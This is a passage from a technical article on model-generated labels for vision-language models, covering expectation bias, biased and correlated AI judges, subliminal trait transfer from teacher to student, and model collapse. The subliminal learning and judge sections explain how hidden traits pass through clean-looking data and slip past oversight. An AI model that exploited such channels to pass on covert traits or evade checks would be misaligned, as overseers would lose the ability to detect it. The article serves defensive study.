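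The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini all answered every question correctly on 66 unaltered pictures. On the altered sets, they averaged 17%. The illusions inflated this average because they had yes-or-no questions and that set included the original versions. Without the illusions, the average was 11%, and for animal legs it was 2%.

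About 76% of all answers matched the usual one, as did 94% of the wrong answers about legs. If the models had simply been bad at counting, they would also have said fairly often that a five-legged dog had three or six legs. People who saw the animals for two seconds counted the legs almost perfectly.

A model's expectation can also come from the rest of the image. Vo and colleagues designed the grids from scratch, so no model could have memorised them, yet 56% of the wrong answers gave the number that fitted the surrounding pattern.

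### Scores in 2026

Newer models do much better on this test, though unevenly. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, published the following scores in *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) and on the product page for ByteDance's *Seed2.0*, its own model family:

| Model | Score on the altered-image test |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.5 |
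| Seed2.0 Pro | 77.4 |
| Seed2.0 Lite, April 2026 version | 80.6 |

ByteDance's own models score highest. The test is public, so a developer could raise a model's score by training it on similar pictures, and the model might still follow expectation instead of the image on other subjects.

A newer and broader test suggests that the problem is still common. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 554 pairs of normal and altered pictures covering 379 subjects, with four possible answers to each question. The models averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. In 77% of their errors on altered pictures, the models gave the number the subject normally has. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on normal pictures (96.9%) but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right, compared with 64.6% for the open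 model Gemma-4-31B. A developer who chose a labeller by its accuracy on normal pictures would therefore have passed over a model that was more accurate on altered ones.

Alzahrani and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which probably lowered the scores a little. When they switched it on for four models, accuracy on altered pictures rose by 3.8 percentage points. Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 consistently solved many image problems, but neither model is in *CounterCount* or in ByteDance's results.

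The effect also occurs outside counting. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) includes altered fashion, industrial and medical images. GPT-5, a 2025 model, correctly answered 61% of the questions about original medical images and 32% of those about altered ones. On the altered medical images, 66% of its answers followed expectation. With industrial images, however, it did better on the altered versions (85%) than on the originals (73%). Because the effect varies by type of image, a developer can't assume that a result for dogs' legs will hold for X-rays or factory parts.

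### Why expectation wins

The language model inside a VLM has learned from a vast amount of text in which dogs have four legs, and most of the training images show the same. When the VLM writes an answer, these statistics compete with what the vision encoder extracted from the picture.

The encoder often extracted the right information. Vo and colleagues took a small VLM, LLaVA-OneVision, and trained a simple classifier on the output of its vision encoder to tell four-legged from five-legged mammals. The classifier was right 95% of the time, but the complete VLM was right only 50% of the time, no better than guessing, because it answered "four" for 99% of the five-legged animals. The classifier may have learned to recognise traces of the image editing as well as legs, so the 95% could overstate how well it distinguished the legs themselves. A classifier trained on the last layer of the language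 model still reached 89%, so most of the information was available just before the VLM answered.

Objects that often appear together cause similar errors in captions. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) attributes invented content mainly to the wording of the instruction and to learned co-occurrence, rather than to weak vision. *Is Your Text-to-Image Model Robust to Caption Noise?* (2024) describes a caption that added that some envelopes were probably for mailing. Nothing in the picture showed this, but "envelopes" and "mailing" often occur together in text.

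Recognising the subject seems to be enough to trigger the expectation. Accuracy hardly changed when Alzahrani and colleagues replaced a word like "parrot" with "animal" in the question, but it rose by 4.3 points when they blurred everything except the parts to be counted.

Bayes' theorem shows how strong the visual evidence would have to be. Suppose a labeller expects 99% of dogs to have four legs and 1% to have five. Its encoder produces a "five legs" signal for 95% of five-legged dogs and, by mistake, for 5% of four-legged ones. When the signal appears, the odds of five legs against four are

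(0.01 / 0.99) × (0.95 / 0.05) = 0.19

This is a probability of 16%, so the labeller should still answer "four". "Five" would be the better answer only if the signal were more than 99 times as likely for a five-legged dog as for a four-legged one.

In a dataset of 10,000 dogs, 100 of them five-legged, the signal would appear for 95 five-legged dogs and 495 ordinary ones. A labeller that followed the signal would be 95% accurate, while one that always answered "four" would be 99% accurate but wrong about every five-legged dog. Training on ordinary images favours the same behaviour in VLMs, although they don't carry out this calculation explicitly. Far fewer than 1% of real dogs have five legs, so the expectation can be much stronger than in this example.

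### Whether the student inherits the error

Models trained on text that contains more invented objects invent more objects. *HalluciDoctor* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2023) studied LLaVA-158K, a widely used set of 158,000 instruction examples. A text-only GPT-4 had written the answers from captions and object positions, without the images, so it filled the gaps with what such scenes usually contain. An object detector indicated that 28.1% of the sentences named something that wasn't in the picture.

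To clean the data, the team used ChatGPT to turn each claim into a question, such as what is standing beside the road. Three VLMs answered it from the image, and ChatGPT deleted claims that their answers didn't support. The team also made a second version with extra examples in which an object appears in a scene where it is rarely found. They then trained two VLMs on each version and had them describe 500 new images:

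| Training data | Data: sentences with an absent object | MiniGPT-4: same measure | mPLUG-Owl: same measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.1% | 35.0% | 32.6% |
| Cleaned | 8.3% | 19.6% | 22.2% |
| Cleaned, with unusual scenes added | – | 16.6% | 19.3% |

Cleaning the training data nearly halved the rate at which MiniGPT-4 invented objects. Its score on a general benchmark also rose, so the improvement didn't come just from the model becoming less capable or more cautious. Both students still had higher rates of invented objects than the cleaned data, which suggests that some of the errors came from their own language models. The experiment measured how often the students invented objects, but not whether they repeated the particular mistakes in their training data.

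Newer caption datasets can contain even more invented details. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training*, checked 1,000 captions from Recap-DataComp-1B, a set of model-written captions for DataComp images. Only 29.7% were free of invented details. The team, at Tencent, trained a captioner on pairs of captions, one accurate and one with invented details, to favour the accurate one. This raised the share of captions without invented details to 77.9%. Models trained on the new captions performed at least 6.2% better across 15 tasks than models trained on the same images with web text. But the new captions were also much more detailed than web text, so this comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from having fewer invented details.

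The missing "rider" class in Griffin and colleagues' driving data is still the most direct evidence of inheritance, although an ambiguous class name may have caused that error rather than an expectation about the scene.

A student can even be wrong more often than its labeller. In Alzahrani and colleagues' pictures with a part removed, models gave the usual number of parts 64–67% of the time. Suppose a labeller marks 650 of 1,000 photographs of three-legged dogs "four legs" and the other 350 "three legs". A student that learns the most common label for such photographs will answer "four" for all of them, raising the error rate from 65% to 100% in one round of training. In pictures with a part added, models gave the usual number only 22–36% of the time. The correct label would then usually be the most common one, and a student with enough examples could do better than its labeller.

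This is a prediction based on the arithmetic of label errors, and Alzahrani and colleagues didn't train any student models. A fairly small experiment could test it. A researcher could have a VLM label a few thousand altered pictures, train one small model on those labels and another on the correct ones, and compare the two on new altered pictures.

### Why confidence and a second model miss these errors

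A confidence threshold like TikTok's would catch the error in the Bayes example, but it helps less as the labeller's expectation gets stronger. The labeller would be only 84% confident that the five-legged dog had four legs, compared with over 99.9% for an ordinary dog with a clear signal, so a threshold of 90% would send the five-legged dog's image to a person. If the labeller instead expected four legs 99.9% of the time, it would be 98% confident in the wrong answer, and the label would pass.

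Vo and colleagues asked o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet how confident they were in their answers. The models' average stated confidence was 91%, but only 18% of the answers were correct. Asking each question five times didn't help much. The models gave their most common answer 93% of the time, and got 73% of the questions wrong in all five runs. A threshold on the probability a model assigns to its answer internally might work better than one on its stated confidence, since the two can differ.

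Adding a second labeller fails to catch errors when both labellers follow the same expectation instead of the image. On the animal pictures, o4-mini gave the usual but wrong number of legs 97% of the time and GPT-4.1 80%. They must therefore have given the same wrong answer for at least 77% of the pictures, and a system that sends only disagreements to people would have missed all of those errors. Choosing a labeller from another company wouldn't have solved this, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't count any animal's legs correctly.

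Using the second model as a verifier has the same weakness. Vo and colleagues showed the five models altered pictures and asked questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" The models answered correctly only 25% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

Cross-checking worked for Yu and colleagues because the three VLMs had the images and GPT-4 didn't. A second model is most useful when it has evidence that the first one lacked. *HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026) found that a second model is less useful for captions by strong VLMs. People marked the errors in captions from several VLMs, and 21 models then scored each sentence for accuracy. Each model was judged by how often it scored a correct sentence above a wrong one, so guessing would give 50%. The best results were 85–87% on captions by older VLMs, but no model exceeded 62% on captions by Gemini 3 Pro.

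Many of these errors concern small details that are hard to see, so not all of them come from expectation. Strong captioners also make fewer errors. GPT-5 made an error in 6.5% of its sentences, compared with 26.6% for ShareGPT, an older captioner. Saito and colleagues still recommend combining a recent captioner with a strong filter. This is reasonable, but the errors left in the dataset will be the ones that models find hardest to detect.

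### Altered images, better questions and different training

Altered images are the best way to find out whether a labeller has this problem, and a developer doesn't need many. If a labeller gives the usual answer for 65% of altered images, a test with 50 of them will show a rate between about 52% and 78% in 95% of cases. That is precise enough to reject the labeller for this task. People need to check the images first, because image generators also tend to produce the usual version. When Vo and colleagues asked Gemini for an Audi logo with five rings, it often produced the normal four. The test also covers only the expectations its designer thought of.

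Changing the question helps less than one might hope. The wording can avoid suggesting an answer, but the picture still reveals the subject. The main attempts had these effects on altered images:

| Change | Models | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to rely only on what is visible | Five models from 2025 | 1.9 |
| Ask the model to check its answer | Five models from 2025 | 2.7 |
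| Warn that some images are altered | 16 models in *CounterCount* | 4.3 |
| Remove the background | Five models from 2025 | 21.1 |
| Show examples and say that this animal is unusual | GPT-4.1, animals only | 51.3 |
| Show examples and say that this animal is unusual | o4-mini, animals only | 8.1 |

The warning about altered images is easy to add and had little effect on normal pictures, so developers have little reason to leave it out. Removing the background helped much more, but it requires another model to find the object first, and accuracy was still only 38%. The large gain for GPT-4.1 depended on a hint that the particular animal had an unusual number of legs. A developer who already knew which pictures were unusual could send them to a person instead.

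Training can make a labeller less prone to this error. Training on Yu and colleagues' unusual scenes reduced invented objects more than cleaning alone did. *PerturboLLaVA* (2025) trains a VLM to rely less on language patterns and more on the image, and reports fewer invented details than earlier methods with no extra training compute. On Vo and colleagues' test, models trained specially for counting, including a large version of Molmo, averaged 36%, about twice the average of the five general models. They also gave the usual answer less than half as often. Molmo's training included many examples of people pointing to objects one by one, which may have taught it to locate things before counting them.

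### Getting unusual images to human reviewers

People are very good at this task. In *CounterCount*, annotators saw each picture for only a few seconds, and their majority answer was right for 97.5% of the altered ones. The difficulty is choosing which images to show them, because when a model labels a dog as having four legs with high confidence, nothing in its output indicates that the dog is unusual.

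A random sample is inefficient for this purpose. In the dataset of 10,000 dogs, a random sample of 590 would contain about six of the 100 five-legged dogs. Reviewing the 590 dogs for which the vision encoder gave a "five legs" signal would instead show people 95 of the five-legged dogs. To read that signal, the developer would need a separate classifier like the one Vo and colleagues trained. That classifier needed about 5,600 generated pictures of mammals and could recognise only one abnormality, so this method suits known risks, such as a missing part in a factory, better than unexpected ones.

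The original web text may offer an easier way to find unusual images. Someone who posts a photograph of a three-legged dog will probably mention the missing leg because it is unusual. A developer could search the text for such mentions and send the matching images to people for review, provided that a CLIP filter hasn't removed the image-text pair and recaptioning hasn't replaced the text.

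## When the judge, the labeller and the trained model are related

Two unrelated models from different companies can make the same mistake about a dog's legs. Models related through shared weights, training data or outputs bring two further risks. A judge may score a related model's answers higher than they deserve, and a student may pick up a related teacher's traits even though nobody can find those traits in the labels.

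### Judges that favour their own students

When one model writes a student's training data and a related model judges the student, the scores tend to be too high. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, named this effect and tested three relations between the data-writing model and the judge:

- *Same model*: GPT-4o writes the data and also judges the student.
- *Inheritance*: one model learned from the other's output, or a developer made it by fine-tuning the other.
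- *Same family*: GPT-4o writes the data, for example, and GPT-4 Turbo judges.

All of these experiments used text models. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the team trained one copy of Mistral-7B and one of Qwen2.5-14B on each set of answers. The three original models then compared pairs of the trained models' answers to two benchmarks of 500 and 805 questions.

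Let W(i, j) be the share of comparisons that the student of model i wins when model j judges, and let A(i, j) be the average of W(i, i) and W(i, j). The *preference leakage score* is

½ × [(W(i, i) − A(i, j)) / A(i, j) + (W(j, j) − A(j, i)) / A(j, i)]

Suppose GPT-4o awards its own student 60% of the wins and Gemini awards that student 40%. Gemini's student then gets 60% from Gemini and 40% from GPT-4o. Both averages are 50%, so the score is (60 − 50) / 50, or 20%.

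| Models that wrote the data and judged | Mistral-7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The score only measures disagreement between the two judges, so the last row doesn't prove that GPT-4o and Llama judged fairly. If both had given GPT-4o's student 70% of the wins because they favoured the same style, the score would have been zero.

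Leakage was higher when the judge was more closely related to the model that wrote the training data. For Mistral students trained on data from GPT-4o and Gemini, it was 23.6% when the same model wrote the data and judged. It fell only to 19–22% when the data came from a Mistral model that had itself been trained on the judge's answers. It was 8.9% with a judge from the same series as the model that wrote the data, and 2.8% with a judge from an older series by the same company.

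Much of the leakage seems to come from style. The judges couldn't recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier was right 82% of the time in identifying which of the three models had taught a student. When another model rewrote the answers to neutralise their style, leakage between the GPT and Gemini judges fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was lowest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics.

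Disagreement between judges can't show which of them is wrong, so Li and colleagues also used comparisons in which people had picked the better answer. Each comparison included an answer from a model, such as Vicuna, that had been trained on GPT models' output. GPT-4 tended to err in favour of these related models. Its error rate was 17.8 percentage points higher when people had preferred the other answer. Changing the prompt didn't help (the gap was 18.3 points), but adjusting the scores with a separate set of examples reduced the gap to 7.3 points.

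This can make a circular dataset look better than it is. Suppose a developer trains one VLM on captions by a model and another on captions by people, and the two are equally good. If the captioning model then judged them with leakage of 23.6%, it would give about 62% of the wins to the VLM trained on its captions, and the developer might discard the human captions. The leakage score also rose with the share of model-written data, so adding more of it could look like steady progress. The effect doesn't always appear. In the Molmo experiments, GPT-4o gave a slightly lower caption score to the version trained on GPT-4o's captions.

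### VLM judges and their own captions

Image captions provide more direct evidence about VLMs. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026), 12 VLMs each captioned 4,500 photographs and then scored all the captions, including their own. A model may rate its own captions highly because they are good, a problem that *Beyond the Surface* (2025) also raises for text judges. The team therefore rescaled the scores to make strict and lenient judges comparable, and measured how far each model's score for its own captions exceeded the average from all 12 judges.

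All 12 models favoured their own captions, whether or not they had human captions for reference. With references, the excess ranged from about 0.5 standard deviations for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GPT-4o to 3.0 for InternVL2.5-8B. Because of the rescaling, a large excess could still be a small difference in the original scores. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave full marks to its own caption, which described wood as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't there.

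Some models also gave high scores to related models. LLaVA-1.5 did this for two successors that reuse parts of its design or training data. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which come from different companies, favoured each other too. Koyama and colleagues couldn't determine why, because the companies don't disclose their training data.

Combining five judges, with weights learned from human ratings, reduced self-preference to 0.15 standard deviations, from 1.08 for GPT-4o alone. Agreement with people stayed about the same on one set of captions and fell slightly on another. A mixed panel is a reasonable way to reduce this bias if the developer can afford to run five models.

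### Traits that pass through unrelated labels

In *subliminal learning*, a student model acquires a teacher's trait from data with no visible sign of that trait. This changes the student itself, whereas a biased judge affects how good the student appears. Cloud, Le and colleagues described the effect in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026.

Their best-known experiment uses numbers. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated it as follows:

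1. An instruction tells the teacher, a language model, that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues sequences such as "378, 232, 489, 550".
3. A filter removes every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. A student that starts from the same model as the teacher trains on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

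The student can start naming the teacher's animal far more often than before. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) extended the test to politicians. A Qwen student mentioned Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers after training on ordinary number sequences, and in about 78% after training on numbers from a teacher told to love Trump.

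A second experiment uses a small network with ten outputs for handwritten digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to classify images of digits using only the first ten outputs. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher did and learns to copy only the teacher's three spare outputs, on images of pure noise. It never receives a digit or a digit label. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) reran the experiment 100 times, and the student still classified 55% of real digits correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

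### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect with a theorem about a student and teacher that start from the same weights. If the student takes one small step towards the teacher's outputs, on any data, the step can't move its weights away from the teacher's.

Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and θ₀ + εd the teacher's weights, where d is a direction of length 1 and ε a small distance. Let J be the matrix that describes how each output changes when each weight changes. On a given input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about εJd. If the student takes a gradient step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by about

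δ = ηε JᵀJd

To compare this change with the teacher's direction, multiply the two:

δ · d = ηε ‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

The right-hand side contains a square, so it can't be negative for any input. The squared distance between student and teacher changes by ‖δ‖² − 2εδ · d. So if the student moves at all, a small enough step brings it closer to the teacher.

A model with two weights, a and b, shows how this transfers a trait. Suppose a controls a love of cats, and the model outputs the number a + 2b. The teacher's a rises by 0.1, which raises its number by 0.1. Training the student to match that number by gradient descent raises the student's a by 0.02 and its b by 0.04. The student now produces the teacher's number and has also acquired a fifth of the teacher's change in a.

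If the teacher acquired its trait through one gradient step that reduced some loss L, the theorem also implies that the student's small step can't increase L, because d points in the direction that reduces L. These results don't follow if the student starts from different weights, because its outputs then differ from the teacher's for many reasons unrelated to the trait, and the two models may use corresponding weights for different things.

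The theorem doesn't cover real training, which takes thousands of steps. In the digit experiment, Kitkana and Arora found that the student's steps pointed slightly towards better digit recognition 78% of the time. When they removed only that part of each step, the student copied the spare outputs just as well, but its digit accuracy fell to 10%. The slight alignment therefore caused the transfer, at least in this small network.

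### Different base models and other limits

A shared base model matters in practice too. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, report as an established finding that a student doesn't learn the teacher's trait if their base models differ. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) is more cautious, describing the effect as most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same base model.

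Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found that a judge model can pass on a trait through its scores alone. Small student models wrote invented syllables or numbers, and a judge model that favoured one animal scored these outputs. Each student learned only from its own outputs and their scores. Of 46 valid combinations of student, judge and animals, 17 showed a clear shift towards the judge's animal. The shifts were small, roughly a 7% change in the relative likelihood of two animals' names, and the researchers detected no shift when the judge came from a different model family.

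Even when the teacher and student start from the same model, the effect varies. Van der Weijden and colleagues found a strong effect in Qwen, a weaker one in Gemma and almost none in Ministral. Some Qwen students named an animal less often after training on numbers generated by a teacher that favoured it.

Nief and colleagues attribute the effect in language models to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. The effect was strongest when this addition was moderately complex, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the model's standing instruction. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50% of its answers with the instruction used in training and 13% without it.

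These are strong reasons to doubt that every model trained on a relative's labels inherits the relative's traits. But the digit network shows the effect without LoRA, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

### Tests on VLMs

VLMs can also learn subliminally, though the measured effects are mostly modest. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov, 2026) compared a teacher trained to choose pictures of a particular animal with a control teacher that chose that animal only half the time. Both teachers then counted coloured shapes in artificial images and wrote eight numbers from a range set by the count, such as 25 to 49 for four shapes.

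The researchers trained two students from the same VLM as the teachers, each on 8,000 of these examples from one teacher. They then asked the students to choose among pictures of six animals. The control student chose the panda 30.5% of the time, and the student of the teacher that preferred pandas chose it 40.4% of the time. This was the largest difference across 48 combinations of model, animal and method of choosing the numbers. With the same model and animal but randomly sampled numbers, the difference was 1.6 points. Preferences for facial features such as beards or hats shifted by 1.3 to 3.5 points, and some of these shifts could be due to chance.

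The panda student's explanations also used more of its teacher's wording, even when both students chose the same picture. A student can therefore pick up its teacher's style from labels that contain only numbers, and a related judge might favour that style.

Amjith and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL students on number sequences without any images. In 53 of 56 students, the internal representation of unrelated images moved towards the subject the teacher was biased towards. When an image generator used a student of a teacher biased towards cats to process its prompts, the share of pictures with cats rose by 8.9 percentage points for one prompt. Colours and art styles hardly changed. Students of a teacher biased against cats also led to more pictures of cats, so the subject passed on more reliably than the teacher's attitude to it.

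Both VLM studies used LoRA, so they don't show whether the effect also occurs when a developer trains all the weights. The student models learned from numbers, and these studies didn't test ordinary captions, boxes or masks.

### What label inspection misses

Checking labels one by one can't reveal this kind of transfer, because no individual label has to be wrong. Hatami and colleagues kept only examples in which the teacher had counted the shapes correctly and written valid numbers, so a human reviewer, or a verifier like those for SAM 3, would have had nothing to reject.

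Examining the whole dataset may not help much either. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish a panda-loving teacher's sequences from ordinary ones. Given one of each, it would rank them correctly about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A more powerful classifier might do better, since the student evidently learns something from the difference.

Testing the trained student is more useful. A developer can train a second student on labels from a teacher without the suspected trait and compare the two students, as in most of these experiments. Amjith and colleagues also translated the changes in a student's weights into words, which identified the trait of nearly every student. Both methods work best when the developer knows what to look for. Using labels from a model with different starting weights avoids much of the problem, so the riskiest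 arrangement is fine-tuning a model on labels from another copy of itself.

### How much a judge from another family adds

Choosing a judge from another model family should reduce preference leakage, and it has mostly prevented subliminal learning in the experiments so far. But a judge also has to catch ordinary mistakes, and unrelated models make many of the same ones.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 text models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. After adjusting for accuracy, this rate was only about 2 percentage points higher for models from the same company, but about 7 points higher on a second leaderboard with 349 models. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

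A judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) asked a large Qwen model to mark answers without an answer key. It marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, but their true scores on a multiple-choice version were 41% and 51%. All nine judges tested favoured models that made similar errors to their own, even after the team allowed for the models' accuracy. Student models tended to gain more from labels by models whose errors differed from theirs, which is another reason to choose an unrelated labeller.

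*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.391 among nine text judges, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means that two judges always fail together. For k judges with an average correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

At a correlation of 0.391, nine judges are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones, and two are equivalent to 1.44. The second judge therefore adds less than half of what an independent one would. Adding more judges at this correlation can't raise the total above the equivalent of 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6, independent judges.

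Suppose each judge gets 20% of yes-or-no labels wrong, and the developer sends every disagreement to a person. For 1,000 labels, the results would be:

| | One judge | Two judges, independent errors | Two judges, correlation 0.391 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels sent to a person | 0 | 320 | 195 |
| Labels accepted without review | 1,000 | 680 | 805 |
| Wrong labels among those accepted | 200 | 40 | 103 |
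| Share of accepted labels that are wrong | 20% | 5.9% | 12.7% |

The second judge is still useful because it exposes nearly half of the first judge's errors. But a developer who assumed the two judges' errors were independent would expect 40 undetected errors and get more than twice as many.

VLMs seem to have a similar problem. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) found that 17 VLMs from eight families were equivalent to only 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters on three sets of image questions. If the formula above applies, their average error correlation was between 0.23 and 0.36, and two such models would be equivalent to about 1.5 to 1.6 independent ones. On 1.5–6.5% of the questions, models with related errors outvoted the best model when it was right.

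Committees of VLMs can still perform well. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) describes a group of fine-tuned VLMs that voted on which parts of other VLMs' answers were invented. The group came first in three of the four languages in a competition, and its models tended to disagree with each other where human annotators also disagreed.

Company names are a poor guide to which judges to combine. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between a Google model and one from the company Writer, yet found that the two gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. Among the nine text judges, the error correlation between pairs ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, so a pair could be equivalent to as many as 1.72 independent judges or as few as 1.25. A developer can find the better pairs by comparing candidate judges' errors on examples that people have labelled.

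## Training repeatedly on a model's own labels

If a judge misses an error, the model trained on that data can repeat the error when it labels data for its successor. Over many rounds, such errors may fade, persist or grow. Most research on this question concerns models that generate their own text or images, and the results only partly apply to models that label real photographs.

### The experiment behind the model-collapse debate

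*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) brought model collapse to wide attention. The paper describes early collapse, in which a model loses rare cases, and late collapse, in which its output barely resembles the original data and often has much less variety.

Their main experiment used OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and a collection of Wikipedia articles:

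1. The team fine-tuned the model on the real articles.
2. The model received each 64-token passage and wrote the next 64 tokens, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original.
3. The team trained the next model on the artificial dataset, had it write another one, and repeated the cycle.

They measured *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. It was 115 before any fine-tuning and 34 after training on the real articles. When the team kept no original data, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points in later models, but it remained well below 115, so those models had still learned part of the task. When every round included a random 10% of the original data, perplexity rose only slightly.

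The later models generated more text to which the original model assigned a high probability, along with some that it would never have generated. The original fine-tuned model continued a passage about medieval church towers with text about revival architecture. By the fifth generation, the continuation was about something translated into more than 100 languages.

The team generated the artificial data with beam search, which probably made the collapse worse. Beam search looks for the most probable continuation, so unusual wording was already less common in the data than under the model's own probabilities.

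### Why rare cases disappear first

The loop can lose variety even without a neural network. Suppose a "model" is just a bell curve with a mean and a variance σ². Each round draws n numbers from the curve, calculates their mean x̄ and variance, and uses these for the next curve. The usual maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is

(1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

The numbers lie closer to their own mean than to the curve's true mean, so this estimate is slightly too small on average, by a factor of 1 − 1/n. After k rounds,

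expected variance = σ² (1 − 1/n)ᵏ

With n = 100, the expected variance after 100 rounds is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37% of the original. A few runs with a large variance pull this average up, and a typical run keeps only about 13%.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias, so the expected variance stays at σ². But Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance in each run still shrinks to zero with probability 1. Chance multiplies the variance by a different factor each round, and equal percentage rises and falls don't cancel. A 20% rise followed by a 20% fall leaves 96% of the original variance. In a typical run with n = 100, about 36% of the variance would remain after 100 rounds.

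Collapse can be very slow when each round has a lot of data. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, found that the number of rounds before collapse grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples per round. With a million samples per round, 100 rounds would remove only 0.01% of the expected variance.

Rare categories are at risk much sooner. If a category has λ examples in the original data and each model reproduces the categories in the proportions it received, Suresh and colleagues show that

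probability that the category survives k rounds ≥ 1 − e^(−λ/k)

Under a sharper version of their formula, a category with two examples has about a 29% chance of surviving ten rounds, one with ten examples has about an 82% chance, and one with 100 is practically certain to survive. A category that gets no examples in any round can never return, because the next model has no examples to learn it from.

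### Recycling labels on real images

In all these loops, the model generates the whole example. If an image generator stops producing scooters, its successor receives no pictures of scooters. A labelling loop keeps the real photographs, so the scooters stay in the dataset and only their labels can go wrong, which a person can correct later. But labels can lose variety too. If a captioner writes "dog" for every dachshund, the next captioner won't learn the word "dachshund" from those captions, however many dachshunds are in the pictures.

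Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, analysed a loop that recycles only the labels. In their mathematical model, an input x has d numerical features, and its true label is a weighted sum of these features plus random noise:

y = x · w* + noise, with noise variance σ²

The first model estimates the weights w* from T real examples. It then writes new labels for the same T inputs, with fresh noise of the same size, and the next model learns from those. If each round's labels replace the old ones, the test error of the nth model is

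E_replace = σ²d / (T − d − 1) × n

If each round adds its labels to all earlier ones, including the real ones, the error is

E_accumulate = σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/n²)

The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The replacement formula comes from earlier work by Dohmatob and colleagues. With ten features and 111 examples per round, the errors as multiples of σ² are:

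| Model | Replace old labels | Replace them with a growing number of new labels | Accumulate all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st (real labels only) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2nd | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| 10th | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| 100th | 10.00 | 0.52 | 0.16 |

The middle column shows that having more labels doesn't explain all of the benefit of accumulation. With a purely synthetic dataset of the same size as the accumulated one, the error still grows without limit, though slowly.

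Accumulation works because each new batch of labels is a smaller share of the total. In round n, fitting all the old labels would give the previous model's weights, and fitting only the new labels would give those weights plus new noise. The new batch is only 1/n of the data, so it moves the weights by only 1/n of its noise. Test error depends on the square of this movement, which is why the sum contains 1/n². With replacement, the weights move by the full amount of the noise every round.

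These formulas assume that the true relation is linear, the features are independent and equally scaled, there are at least d + 2 examples, and the models use ordinary least squares without regularisation. They also assume that the model adds random noise to its labels. Many labelling systems instead take the model's most likely answer. In this mathematical model, training on noise-free predictions would give the next model exactly the same weights, so the loop would neither harm nor improve the model.

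The most important assumption for VLM labels is that the errors are random. Suppose each round of labelling also pushes the weights by the same amount b in the same direction, because the labeller is always biased towards the usual answer. By the reasoning above, accumulation adds b/2 in the second round, b/3 in the third and so on. By the 100th model, the weights would be off by about 4.2b with accumulation and 99b with replacement. Keeping the old labels greatly slows the growth of a systematic error but doesn't stop it, because the sum has no upper limit.

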